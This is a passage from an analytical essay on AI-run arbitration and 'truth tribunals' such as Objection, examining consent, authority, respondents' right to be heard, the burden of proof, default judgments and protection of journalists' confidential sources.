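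AI makes it easier to check whether tenants' submissions affect the verdict. An auditor can run the same file through the model twice, once with the tenant's submission and once without it, which isn't possible with a human judge, who would remember the first trial. The auditor can repeat this over several hundred cases, and some of the submissions should contain a planted document that ought to settle the matter in the tenant's favour. If the verdicts hardly ever change, the hearing is a formality, even if the tenants think it is fair.

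### A correct ruling without a hearing

A ruling that is correct but was reached unfairly is the hardest case for anyone who thinks accuracy is not enough. Suppose a reporter writes that the director of a charity charged a family holiday to the charity's account. The director pays an operator for a ruling and submits bank records showing that she paid for it herself. The operator sends its notice to an email address that the reporter no longer uses. The model finds the reporter's claim false. The operator publishes the verdict and lowers the reporter's public reliability score. The records are genuine, and when the reporter later learns of the case, she has nothing that would have changed the result.

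She has grounds for complaint even though her claim was false and a hearing would only have delayed the correction, because nobody knew this when the operator published the verdict. Suppose the operator receives 100 files like this one, all one-sided and equally convincing, and the complainant is in the right in 85. A model that always rules for the complainant will be correct 85 times. In the other 15 cases, the respondent has a document, such as a second invoice, that would have exposed the mistake. The director's file is one of the 85, but on the day of the ruling nobody could have told it apart from the 15. The operator has to be able to justify its procedure for all 100 files, and it can't if a working email address would have prevented some of the errors.

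It is harder to say whether the reporter would have a complaint if hearings never changed anything. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, would probably say yes, because he thinks law respects people by treating them as having a perspective of their own to present. Huq doubts that taking part has that much value apart from its effect on results. This is where Fuller's view and Volokh's really differ, but an operator can seldom use it as an excuse for not hearing respondents, because the only way to learn that they never have anything useful to add is to ask many of them.

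A finding can therefore be well supported even when the ruling lacks authority. The bank records are still good evidence, and the reporter's newspaper should use them to correct the article. The operator should restore her score and stop presenting the verdict as a judgment on her until she has had a chance to answer. It would be different if she had received the notice in good time and ignored it, because Fuller's definition requires only the opportunity to answer. Urgency can also justify acting before hearing from the person affected, as when a platform hides a post that gives a false polling station address on election day. The platform can hide the post for the day, but it should hear from the person who wrote it before making the decision permanent.

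## Consent and authority: who may be judged by an AI system

A court can rule on people who never agreed to it, because public law obliges them to appear and lets officials enforce the result. Private decision-makers need another source of authority, which for an arbitrator is the parties' agreement. A press council has authority only over its members, so IPSO rules against the newspaper that signed its contract, not the individual reporter. A platform relies on its terms of service. X or Meta can delete a post because the user accepted its rules on joining, but neither can fine the user or give orders to somebody who has no account.

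Objection had no authority over Gary Baum when it named him in "Sackler v Baum". No law gave the company power over him, and he couldn't have accepted its authority by joining, because it has no members. His article appeared five years before the service launched, so he can't have agreed in advance to let it judge his work. Objection had only the freedom any critic has to investigate an article, question its author and publish a conclusion, and an author has no duty to answer a critic.

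On its help pages, Objection described itself as a review platform and "not a court of law", and said its determinations could bind people only if both sides had signed its "Truth Arbitration Agreement" beforehand. But it also threatened journalists with a "default judgment" if they declined to take part. A court can enter a default judgment because the defendant broke a duty to appear, and someone who has no such duty does not default by choosing not to reply.

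It was also difficult for an author to end a case. Under Objection's *How can an author stop an investigation?*, the author had to retract the article, correct it or apologise, and the case ended only if the complainant was satisfied. Objection accepted complaints about personal blogs, newsletters and AI chatbots' answers as well as the work of professional reporters.

### What counts as consent

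Agreement gives a private judge authority over someone if they knew what they were agreeing to, had a real alternative, and could refuse without penalty. This includes knowing that a model will decide or draft the ruling, under what rules, and with what consequences. An alternative is real if it would meet the same need without excessive expense or hardship. A penalty is something worse than not getting the deal, such as a public record that counts against the person for refusing. All three conditions are matters of degree, and courts enforce many contracts that barely meet them, so a clause can be legally valid and still give the loser little reason to accept the ruling.

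**Opting in after a dispute.** The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does well on these conditions. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) explains that if either side refuses it, the case goes to a human arbitrator at the same institution. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) quotes Svetlana Gitman of the association, who said in a webinar that "no one can force you to do it." Refusing does have drawbacks, since Akin Gump reports that the association projects a small documents-only case will take 30 to 45 days with the AI arbitrator and 60 to 75 without it, and that trials showed cost savings of 35% or more. But everybody used the slower procedure before, so a contractor who refuses is no worse off than he was.

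The information given to the parties is less satisfactory. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) collects comments on the system from several construction and arbitration lawyers. Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler credited the association with being open about its model, data and testing. Laurens Wilkes and two colleagues pointed out that the parties may not see the draft award the model gives to the human arbitrator. A losing contractor who hasn't seen the draft can't tell how much of it the arbitrator changed. Omer Er wanted institutions to disclose how much the AI is involved, under rules that parties can't waive, so that the parties' consent is informed.

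Section 2 of the Federal Arbitration Act, the main American statute on arbitration, makes written agreements to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" unless ordinary contract law gives a reason to undo them (quoted in Bigelow 2025). The law treats agreements about an existing dispute and clauses about possible future disputes alike, but the consent is very different. Unlike a customer who accepts a standard-form clause by ticking a box while buying a phone, a subcontractor who opts in after the roof leaks knows how much money is at stake and what documents he has.

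Bigelow lists four ways that California law recognises for companies to collect this second kind of consent. In a clickwrap, the user clicks to accept the terms; in a scrollwrap, the user has to scroll through them first. A sign-in wrap is a notice near the registration button saying that anyone who registers accepts the terms. A browsewrap is a link to the terms somewhere on the site, and the company treats use of the site as acceptance.

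American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such a clause because the user probably never noticed it. JustAnswer, a website that sells answers from experts, put its notice beneath a "Start my trial" button on the payment page. A California appeal court held that the notice was not conspicuous enough to bind customers, according to Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes and Consumer Class Actions Update* (2022). A bigger notice would have solved JustAnswer's legal problem, but customers would still have had to accept the clause or go without the service.

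Some companies let customers opt out of arbitration and keep the service. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, says in *Opt out of arbitration form* (2022) that the deadline is often 30 to 60 days after signing. It advises people to opt out even when they have no complaint, since they can always agree to arbitrate later. OnFrontiers' *How do I opt out of arbitration in the Expert Participation Agreement?* describes a fairly generous opt-out. Experts who joined the company's platform after 11 August 2026 had 30 days to send an email with their name and a sentence of refusal, and the company promised that this would not affect their standing. This gives experts a real alternative without penalty, but anyone who doesn't read the terms within a month is still bound to arbitrate.

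So far, the association's opt-in rule has kept its AI arbitrator clear of this problem. Mayer Brown wondered whether parties would start naming the AI arbitrator in their contracts, before any dispute arises. That would be unremarkable in a contract between two builders, but in a consumer contract, agreement could come to mean that one side drafted a clause and the other clicked to accept it.

Oligarch Watch reported in *An oligarch's dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* that Objection advised potential clients to make journalists sign a standard contract before an interview, sending any resulting dispute to Objection. In a sample exchange on the company's site, the founder of an AI firm asks a reporter from the long-defunct *New York Tribune* to sign, and the reporter replies, "Sure, no problem, signed." D'Souza hoped that Objection would become a "Court of Arbitration" that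 people agreed to use before speaking to journalists, according to Ward-Brennan in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*.

The request isn't outrageous in itself. People often attach conditions to interviews, such as not being named, and nobody is obliged to talk to a reporter. A small outlet might prefer a quick arbitration to a libel suit that could bankrupt it before trial. If a reporter refuses to sign and the interview falls through, she has lost a deal, which isn't a penalty in the sense used here.

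The other two conditions are harder to meet. The reporter would sign before writing the article, so she couldn't know which sentence might be judged or what evidence she would need to defend it. Whether she had an alternative would depend on her employment. A staff reporter on a large paper can often work from documents and other people, but a freelancer is less able to. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Oppressive freelance contracts add to the chill on journalism* describes a freelancer named Bouchard, who has to weigh a fee of perhaps a few hundred dollars against the risk of financial ruin under publishers' contracts. Those contracts are a separate problem, but a freelancer already in that position would find it hard to turn down the one interview that would sell her story. If every senior executive in an industry required reporters to sign before an interview, staff reporters would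 be in much the same position.

Signing an agreement also can't give consent for people who didn't sign it. According to Oligarch Watch, D'Souza told TechCrunch that journalists would need to upload information identifying their anonymous sources to Objection's AI systems. Suppose a nurse tells a reporter about falsified records at a hospital, and the hospital's director has made the reporter sign. The reporter would have to either reveal the nurse's identity to a company the nurse has never heard of or defend the article without the best evidence for it, though the nurse agreed to neither.

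### Whether an AI can lawfully be an arbitrator

The law may prohibit an AI arbitrator even if both sides fully understand and want one. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, two of the lawyers in Er and colleagues' collection, write that France and the United Arab Emirates require arbitrators to be human, citing Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure and Article 10(1) of the Emirates' 2018 arbitration law. Article 1450 is one of the French code's rules for domestic arbitration, so its effect on an international case held in Paris is less certain.

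The Federal Arbitration Act has no such requirement and doesn't define "arbitrator". Congress plainly had people in mind when it passed the Act in 1925. Daniel Guadalupe, another contributor to the collection, asks how courts would apply the standards for setting an award aside to an AI, and who would be responsible for a defective award. For example, a hidden instruction to believe landlords' photographs looks like partiality, but the operator who wrote it is the partial one, and the Act refers only to arbitrators. A party who agreed to a human arbitrator has a simpler complaint if a model decides instead, which is the argument in *LaPaglia v. Valve*.

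Awards that must be enforced abroad are also subject to the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that most countries have joined. It requires courts to enforce awards made in other member countries unless one of seven grounds for refusal applies. The losing party must prove any of the first five, but a court can raise the last two itself. The "seat" is the country whose law governs the arbitration.

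| Ground for refusing enforcement | How an AI award might fall under it |
| --- | --- |
| The arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party lacked capacity: Article V(1)(a) | The loser had no reasonable chance to notice the clause |
| The loser had no proper notice or could not present its case: V(1)(b) | The system never processed one side's exhibits |
| The award goes beyond what the parties submitted: V(1)(c) | The parties asked about an unpaid invoice, and the model also ruled on repairs |
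| The tribunal or procedure departed from the agreement or, where there was none, from the law of the seat: V(1)(d) | The parties agreed to a human, and a model decided |
| The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside: V(1)(e) | The seat requires a human arbitrator, and its court annulled the award |
| The enforcing country does not allow arbitration of the subject: V(2)(a) | The same as for a human award |
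| Enforcement would violate the enforcing country's public policy: V(2)(b) | Its courts consider judgment by a machine fundamentally unjust |

Under Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, the parties' agreement takes precedence over the law of the seat, so a clause that explicitly names an AI arbitrator protects the award better than a vague one. But a court at the seat can still annul the award, and Article V(1)(e) then allows courts in other countries to refuse to enforce it. Parties who want an AI to decide would have to choose a seat whose courts accept AI arbitrators and check that courts would enforce the award wherever the loser might have assets.

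Akin Gump raises a more basic objection, that an AI award may fall outside the Convention because Article I(2) refers to awards "made by arbitrators". That reading is open to challenge, because the article's drafters wrote it in 1958 to make clear that the Convention covers awards from permanent arbitration institutions as well as from arbitrators appointed for a single case, not to exclude machines. Arguing the point would still be expensive for a party that only wants to collect an unpaid invoice.

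The American Arbitration Association avoids most of this by having a human sign the award. Akin Gump thinks this may reduce the risk of a successful challenge but not remove it. The firm also notes that the European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges apply the law to facts as "high-risk", along with similar systems in private dispute resolution. High-risk systems are allowed, but they carry duties on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The oversight duty is difficult for a service marketed as having no human involved.

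### Arbitrus.ai and the case for full automation

The founders of Arbitrus.ai, an American service due to launch in February 2025, see contract as the way to get AI judges without waiting for legislators. They are Kimo Gandall, then a Harvard law student; Kenny McLaren, a computer scientist; and Brian Potts, a lawyer. LawNext summarised "We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It.", a law review article they wrote with Jack Kieffaber, a judicial clerk. They argue that no one will ever switch the federal courts over to a single robot, but that businesses already choose private judges under the Federal Arbitration Act, so an automated arbitrator can start there, with contract disputes. They promised more consistent decisions than human arbitrators make, within three days of the final hearing and at a tenth of the usual cost.

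The system's statistical models vote on the basic outcome, language models then write the legal reasoning, and a separate program called Ra.ai checks the result. Humans were also to review the output, at least at first, so the early service would be less automated than one would expect from the argument for it. Hearings are largely in writing, though Potts told LawNext that parties may submit video evidence, including cross-examination of witnesses.

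For a commercial claim under $75,000, the published fees were $2,500 at filing and $2,500 at closing. Fees on the roofing subcontractor's $40,000 claim would therefore total an eighth of the disputed sum, which may still be cheap for commercial arbitration. Consumer fees started at $225.

The founders tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes. They reported that it invented nothing, addressed every issue, and grounded its answers in relevant case law with two narrow exceptions. These results are useful for evaluating a product that writes legal documents, but they don't measure whether the right side won. The hypothetical disputes also lacked the gaps in evidence that real ones can have, such as a respondent's lost emails.

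Smiley and Rogers, two more of the lawyers in Er and colleagues' collection, want to keep a human in the process for now, partly so that the parties have a person to hold to account. They also doubt that anyone can train a model to be "fair and reasonable" in the sense many construction contracts intend. But they expect that courts should in time enforce clauses that explicitly leave such judgments to AI-assisted decision-makers, because arbitration rests on the parties' freedom to choose. That seems right for two companies with lawyers, since it is hard to see who is wronged if both have examined the program and want it to judge them.

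The argument from choice is much weaker where only one side chooses. Smiley and Rogers predict that parties will build "shadow" models that imitate an AI arbitrator and rehearse their arguments on them. A large company could run similar tests earlier, when it drafts its terms. Say a retailer runs 500 old customer disputes through three AI arbitrators and finds that it would have won 55%, 61% and 72% of them. It then names the third arbitrator in its contract. Customers who click to accept the contract have no way to measure the clause's likely effect, as the retailer did. Companies already track how human arbitrators rule, but they can't test one on 500 old disputes before hiring her.

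Volokh proposes that a consumer group and a business group jointly endorse an AI arbitrator after testing it. This would do much to correct the imbalance of information between businesses and their customers, because someone on the customers' side would have seen the same figures as the business. The founders of Arbitrus.ai call their eventual goal an "Arbitration State", in which private automated systems handle a growing share of legal conflicts. The further these systems spread from commercial contracts into consumer ones, the more they need something like Volokh's joint endorsement.

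### Private rulings on people who refuse

Nobody needs an author's permission to say that an article is wrong, and book reviewers and fact-checkers don't ask for it. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites whether or not they consent. When pressure from the US Federal Trade Commission cut NewsGuard off from the big advertising companies, Techdirt defended NewsGuard's ratings as opinions that the government should not punish. Anyone who wants the law to stop Objection from publishing verdicts needs a rule that would spare NewsGuard, and it is hard to write one that doesn't rest on a preference for one company over the other.

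Objection's supporters can add that the press also judges people without their consent. The company's launch announcement, which Ward-Brennan quotes, called the press the "de facto judge of public truth" and said no one had an efficient way to examine its verdicts. According to Roush, D'Souza told Baum that "many journalists are more powerful than billionaires" and that chief executives had called him in tears over a single article. The comparison with billionaires is hard to take seriously from a company whose investors include several very rich men, but the underlying point is fair. A reporter who accuses a landlord of fraud doesn't get the landlord's consent, so she can't object merely because someone assesses her work without hers.

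American law generally protects criticism of this kind, but the use of AI complicates matters. In their podcast *AI And Free Speech*, Volokh and Bambauer ask whether the First Amendment covers the output of a model that has no self to express. In *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?*, Samiul Huq (2026) describes how a federal court in Florida approached the question in May 2025. (He is not the Huq who wrote on the right to a human decision.) A mother had sued Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The court let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's words were speech. It also considered Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she asked whether a human has really chosen to express something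 when AI produces the content.

On that test, an operator like Objection is better placed than the maker of a chatbot. People at Objection chose the case, wrote the instructions and decided to publish the verdict under the company's name. Its position would be weaker if nobody read the verdicts before they went online. The protection also has limits, because false factual statements that damage someone's reputation can be libel. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that a court let such a claim proceed, brought by the subject of the television series *Black Bird*.

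Critics of the format object less to the opinion than to its presentation as a legal ruling. Dawes calls Objection "a hallucination of the legal process" and urges journalists to refuse to engage with it, since Thiel, unlike a court, can't compel them. Dawes still expects that a visit from a former FBI agent would frighten reporters. Oligarch Watch lists the official trappings: case numbers, a "jury", the investigators' careers in intelligence, and titles such as "Public v The Wall Street Journal". The titles are especially presumptuous because the law authorises prosecutors to bring cases in the public's name, whereas Objection's own employees started these.

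Oligarch Watch also describes a third early ruling, besides those on Joe Rogan and Brigitte Macron, in which Objection found that sexual abuse had taken place at a Christian summer camp in Missouri. A tribunal that upholds a report of a crime clears the reporter but also condemns the accused. The people who ran the camp were in the same position as Baum, except that the case wasn't nominally about them.

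Objection's court-like presentation matters only if people take its verdicts seriously. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told SAN that she would worry more about AI lending the verdicts "an air of objectivity" if she thought people would do so. She still expected the service to send mobs after journalists, which requires only that some people find a verdict useful. If she is right about readers, the false appearance of authority is mostly a matter of bad taste, and harassment is the real problem. Objection's designers presumably did expect people to take the verdicts seriously, since they gave the cases numbers.

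The free-speech defence therefore justifies less than Objection wanted. It covers the verdict on Baum's article as criticism, but not as a judgment. If the same file were titled "An investigation of Gary Baum's article, paid for by Michael Sackler", the documents in it would be just as persuasive. Objection had no right to claim any authority that the file would lose without the word "tribunal".

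## The right to be heard and the burden of proof

The right to be heard is the right to know an allegation and answer it before anyone rules on it. It matters most to people in Baum's position, because nobody can say they accepted the procedure's faults by signing up to it. The right has five parts: notice of the exact allegation, enough time to answer, access to the other side's evidence, a chance to challenge that evidence, and a decision based only on the record. If one part is missing, the others can be useless. For example, a respondent who has a month to reply but never sees the invoice used against her can do little except deny everything.

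### How five systems hear the respondent

The table compares an ordinary civil case in a US federal court with two British press regulators (IPSO and Impress), the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, and Objection. Impress is a smaller rival to IPSO whose members are mostly local and independent publishers.

| | US federal court | IPSO | Impress | AI arbitrator | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
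| Notice of the allegation | Formal delivery of a written complaint | The complaint and the code clauses it raises | The complaint and the code clauses it raises | A brief overview of the claim | The challenged claims and the complainant's reading of them |
| Time to answer | 21 days for a first answer, then usually months to gather evidence | Up to 28 days to settle with the complainant, then time to answer IPSO | Up to 21 days to deal with the complaint, then time to answer Impress | 10 business days for a brief response, and 10 more after the claimant files evidence | 24 hours for a first response, then a time limit for evidence |
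| Sight of the evidence | Yes, with power to demand documents | Yes, what the other side sends in | Yes, what the other side sends in | Yes, what the other side files | Yes, in a shared case file |
| Chance to challenge it | Cross-examination and counter-evidence | Written comments | Written comments | One full written answer | Counter-evidence and challenges to authenticity |
| Decision confined to the record | Yes, apart from facts beyond reasonable dispute | Normally the written file | Normally the written file | Yes | In principle, but past credibility may count |

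Notice has to reach the respondent, and the sender should be able to prove that it did. Objection's *Author Notifications & Rights* lists email, phone, WhatsApp, other direct messages, post, the author's account on the site, and a comment under the article as ways to give notice. The company treats authors as notified once they receive the message, and lets them raise improper notice in an appeal. But many reporters never read the comments under their articles, and the company would struggle to show that a particular reporter had. Baum did get an email, but it baffled him, according to WBUR's *Objection* (2026), a radio interview with him. An unexpected message from an unknown company, with a link and a countdown clock, also looks much like phishing.

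Notice should also establish what the disputed words mean. In English libel cases, a judge decides this, often before the trial. Under Objection's *Author FAQ*, an author who thinks the complainant has misread a statement can submit another interpretation. The AI then writes an allegation, and the complainant chooses between that and the author's version. Collins's remark that Sackler was "seeking an identity makeover" could mean that Sackler wanted better publicity or that his ethical investing was a sham. A complainant who has paid thousands of dollars will naturally choose the version that is easier to refute.

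The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) allow much more time than Objection. The respondent has 10 business days to agree to the process and send a brief response. The claimant then has 10 to file evidence and arguments, the respondent has 10 to answer, and the claimant has 10 to reply. A contractor can therefore have six weeks from learning of the roofing claim to file his evidence, and he can ask for another five business days. The claimant files the last argument on the claim, but both sides can still comment on the AI's summaries of their cases.

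Objection splits the author's response into two stages. The author first acknowledges the complaint, proposes an interpretation or offers a correction. The author submits evidence later, so the 24 hours are not meant for the whole defence. But SAN reported that the company promised rulings in as few as three days, and Baum would have had to find notes for an article he wrote in 2021.

Besides challenging the complainant's evidence, authors can add their own money to the "bounty" that pays for the investigation. Objection's *Evidence & Standards* also allows parties to explain why their evidence is relevant, but bans "advocacy or persuasive argument". The company may have wanted to stop parties from winning because they write better, a reasonable worry when language models are the judges. For Fuller, though, the opportunity to present reasoned arguments is part of what makes a procedure adjudication.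 If the complainant submits genuine emails that show only half of a conversation, the reporter has to argue that they are misleading.

The association's rules confine both the AI and the human arbitrator to what the parties have submitted. Objection promised something similar, but its *Glossary* describes a panel that combines the evidence with "historical credibility signals". If these include a reporter's Honor Index, a reporter who loses one case starts the next with a lower score, which could make her more likely to lose again. Courts generally exclude evidence of past wrongdoing if its only purpose is to suggest that the person did wrong this time.

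### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Suppose a reporter wrote that a charity's director had charged a family holiday to the charity, and the bank has since destroyed its records. The only evidence left is the reporter's memory of a document and the director's denial. On this evidence, the article stands if the director has to prove it false, but the reporter loses if she has to prove it true.

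In a mock trial at the University of North Carolina, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury for Henry, a teenager accused of helping with a robbery. UNC (2025) reports that ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because the victim had identified Henry immediately and consistently. After discussion, all three models acquitted him because the evidence didn't establish that he shared the robber's intent. The charge was criminal, so it required proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the victim had sued Henry for damages, the same evidence might have been enough, since a civil claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

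Objection expresses its civil standard as a "confidence interval of at least 51%" in favour of one interpretation. A confidence interval is a range, such as 40% to 60%, so the company presumably means a probability. But a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this point in 1977 with a story about a rodeo. The organisers count 1,000 people in the seats but have sold only 499 tickets, so 501 people must have got in without paying. The probability that any given spectator is a gatecrasher is therefore 50.1%. Few people would think it fair to make him pay damages on that basis, because none of the evidence is about him. A model could make the same mistake if it ruled against an article mainly because tabloid stories of that kind are often wrong.

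Objection places the burden of proof on the author, and the complainant need not submit evidence. By contrast, the association closes a case if the claimant files no submission and the respondent has made no counterclaim. Objection's pages conflict, however. The company tells authors in one place that they must disclose the basis for their statement, and in another that content is "presumed as published until evidence demonstrates otherwise". If that phrase means an article stands until somebody disproves it, the complainant bears the burden.

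Putting the burden of proof on the author is defensible. Someone accused of taking unspecified bribes can hardly prove that they never took one, while the reporter should have notes showing why she believed the accusation. English libel law also requires publishers to prove that a defamatory statement is substantially true. But the claimant must first show serious harm to their reputation, and a publisher who can't prove truth may still have a public-interest defence. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove that the statement is false. Objection put the burden on the author, as English law does, but didn't require complainants to show harm. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* noted that a competitor or a stranger could file a complaint about an article that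 didn't mention them.

A fairer arrangement would require the complainant to first produce evidence that casts real doubt on the article, such as a receipt for the holiday. The reporter would then have to explain what she relied on. If the evidence was still evenly balanced, the tribunal would make no finding against either of them. Courts often shift the duty to produce evidence between the parties in this way without shifting the burden of persuasion.

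### Missing evidence and silence

Objection gives a verdict of "indeterminable" when it finds the evidence "insufficient or too conflicting" for a clear conclusion, perhaps because the parties submitted little or the claim is inherently hard to verify. Neither side wins. This is an advantage over a civil court, which normally has to decide for one party or the other.

The "indeterminable" verdict is hard to reconcile with the company's other rules. If one interpretation wins at 51%, only cases between 49% and 51% are left over, and language models seldom have a reason for giving such a precise probability. If authors bear the burden of proof, missing evidence should count against them, but under this verdict it counts against nobody. The system prompt would have to tell the models which rule to follow, because otherwise two models could agree about every document in the file and still return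 different verdicts.

How a tribunal should treat missing evidence depends on why it is missing. If a flood destroyed the charity's accounts, the tribunal can infer nothing about the director from their absence. If she shredded them after the complaint arrived, it can reasonably infer that they would have hurt her case. English judges have reasoned this way since at least 1722, when a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stone. The goldsmith wouldn't produce it in court, so the judge told the jury to assume that it was of the finest quality unless he did. A party may also have a legitimate reason to withhold evidence. Courts don't normally hold it against her, for example, if she won't reveal her conversations with her lawyer.

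An author who doesn't respond also leaves evidence missing, but Objection penalizes them for it. *Declining & Default Judgment* says that a default judgment against an author lowers the Honor Index, and the company warns that it may also affect the author's standing with editors and readers. An author who wins gains more credibility if they took part. So a reporter who answers with thin evidence might get "indeterminable", while one who ignores the email gets a default judgment on much the same evidence.

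Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, considers what people may infer when somebody doesn't object. Lackey rejects the usual view that conversation is cooperative, so listeners can be expected to speak up if they hear something false. That view describes ideal conditions and leaves out the circumstances of people whom society systematically marginalises. A staff reporter on a national paper isn't marginalised in this way, but reporters also have reasons for silence unrelated to whether their work is true. An editor may forbid a reply, or a freelancer may not be able to afford a lawyer to check one.

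A reporter's silence may be only weak evidence that an article is false. Suppose that, based on the documents alone, a model assigns a 50% probability that an article is false. Suppose also that notices from companies like Objection are ignored by 70% of reporters whose articles are false and 60% of those whose articles are true. Learning that the reporter stayed silent should then raise the probability that the article is false to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%. That small increase is enough to meet a 51% standard.

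Courts enter default judgments because defendants could otherwise block a case by not appearing. They can also reopen a default judgment for good cause, such as a summons that went to the wrong address. A private critic doesn't need default judgments, because an author's silence can't stop the critic from publishing. Objection could have recorded that the author did not reply, decided on the documents it had, and left the score unchanged.

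### Confidential sources

Objection's rules are hardest on reporters who have promised to protect a source. The Intercept reported that the company ranks evidence by how close it is to the event and puts untraceable anonymous sources last. In an interview with TechCrunch (*Full transcript*, 2026), D'Souza described five levels, from an "unimpeachable" original document that a court would accept down to a rumour. The company's evidence standards go further and make material inadmissible if it lacks sourcing or can't be verified.

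The reporter who learned of falsified hospital records from a nurse must therefore break a promise or try to meet the burden of proof without the nurse's evidence. If the reporter refuses to take part, she risks a default judgment. Her score may suffer even if nobody complains, because Ward-Brennan lists the use of anonymous sources as one of four things that lower a journalist's rating. (The others are emotive language, clickbait and politicised language.)

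D'Souza replied, in an interview with TechCrunch, that the subject of a story can criticise what an anonymous source alleges but can't test the source's credibility. For example, the hospital's director might have disciplined the nurse a month earlier for losing the records in question. If he knew she was the source, he could tell readers about this, and they might think differently about her story. The interviewer answered that reporters put their findings to the subject before they publish. That lets the director dispute the allegation, but it doesn't help him show that the nurse has a grudge.

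The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* also notes that many organisations have policies of rarely relying on anonymous sources but frequently do so in practice. D'Souza's example was a *Financial Times* story about an early investor in OpenAI who had doubts about the company's business model. Such an investor may well have money at stake, and has less to fear than the nurse.

D'Souza said that no court lets one side rely on evidence the other can't see. That is true of ordinary trials, but since 2013 British civil courts have been able to hear sensitive national security evidence without one party present. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents that party's interests but generally can't discuss the secret material with them. Many lawyers dislike this exception for the reason D'Souza gave.

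The leading European case on protecting journalists' sources is *Goodwin v. United Kingdom*. In 1989 a source told William Goodwin, a trainee reporter at *The Engineer*, that a company was in financial trouble. The information apparently came from a confidential corporate plan that had gone missing. An English court banned publication and then ordered Goodwin to hand over notes that would identify his source, so that the company could pursue whoever was responsible. He refused, and the court fined him £5,000.

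In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held, by 11 votes to 7, that the disclosure order and the fine had violated the journalist's freedom of expression. The judges reasoned that sources who fear exposure will stop helping the press to inform the public, so a state can force disclosure only for an overriding public interest. The ban on publication had already prevented most of the harm to the company, and the company's wish to unmask a disloyal employee was not enough to justify the disclosure order. Human Rights Guide, an online legal handbook, explains that sources are also protected against indirect attempts to identify them, such as searching a reporter's home or listening to her calls.

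American protection is patchier because there is no general federal statute and the states differ. In 2015 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press described North Carolina's privilege as qualified, meaning a court can override it, while Texas gave confidential sources absolute protection in most criminal cases but only qualified protection in civil ones. In July 2026 federal prosecutors withdrew subpoenas to *New York Times* reporters after a judge questioned whether they had followed the rules for obtaining evidence from journalists. *DOJ Withdraws NY Times Subpoenas* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the prosecutors were looking for whoever leaked information about security flaws in an aircraft that President Trump had received from Qatar.

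None of this law stops Objection from lowering a score. *Goodwin* restrains governments and their courts, and a company that only asks for a name doesn't compel anyone to give it. But the judges' reasoning was about how sources behave, and the nurse will be just as reluctant to talk if the pressure on her reporter comes from a company. When SAN asked D'Souza about an Iranian dissident whose life would be in danger if she spoke openly, he said he admired people with the courage to do so.

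The Editors' Code, which the press council IPSO enforces, gives journalists "a moral obligation to protect confidential sources". Impress, another press council, requires publishers to protect a source who was promised confidentiality, unless the source has been manifestly dishonest. That exception answers part of D'Souza's complaint, because a source exposed as a liar loses the protection.

Neither code makes an anonymous source sufficient proof. IPSO can examine whether a newspaper took care over accuracy without itself learning the source's name, by checking whether documents or other people supported the story and whether the reporter asked the subject for comment. A paper that printed a damaging allegation on one unnamed person's word can still lose. The reporter may have to defend her article without her best evidence, but she doesn't lose merely for withholding the name.

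D'Souza told TechCrunch that he had asked his engineers for a way to verify sources without exposing them. The reporter would upload a recording or proof of identity, an AI would assess it, and the system would issue a certificate with a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long file from its hash.

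A hash can therefore prove that the reporter hasn't altered the recording since she uploaded it, but not that the nurse told the truth. It also doesn't hide the nurse from the AI, which has to process the recording to assess it. The recording would pass through the operator's computers and perhaps a developer's, and a court might order either company to hand over what it had kept. D'Souza conceded part of the problem, saying that the system couldn't send OpenAI's model a file about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Hashing alone doesn't protect very short files either. If the reporter uploaded only a name, the hospital's director could hash every employee's name and look for a match, unless the system added secret random characters first.

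Even with the certificate, the director could not challenge the nurse's credibility. He would have an AI's assurance that she is credible instead of an editor's. In SAN's own newsroom, both the reporter and an editor must know an anonymous source's identity, and an editor can call the source and ask how she knows.

The combined weight of anonymous sources is also hard to judge. In April 2026 Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, sued *The Atlantic* for $250 million over a report of excessive drinking and unexplained absences, which he denied. The magazine had cited more than two dozen unnamed people, and D'Souza told SAN that this was exactly the kind of dispute Objection should resolve. Two dozen people who each saw the same thing are very strong evidence. If they all heard it from one colleague, they are hardly better than a single source, and an outsider can't tell which is the case. An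 AI tribunal that knows only the number of sources should therefore rule the report "indeterminable" and leave the reporter's score unchanged.

### What a trial can examine

In 2023 *The New York Times*, relying on an anonymous source, reported that the college basketball player Kai Spears had been in a car involved in a fatal shooting in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. Three of his teammates had been at the scene, but he had not. The newspaper published a correction within days, and Spears sued later that year. On 20 August 2026, after a nine-day trial, a federal jury in Alabama awarded him $9.25 million, according to the Associated Press' *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026).

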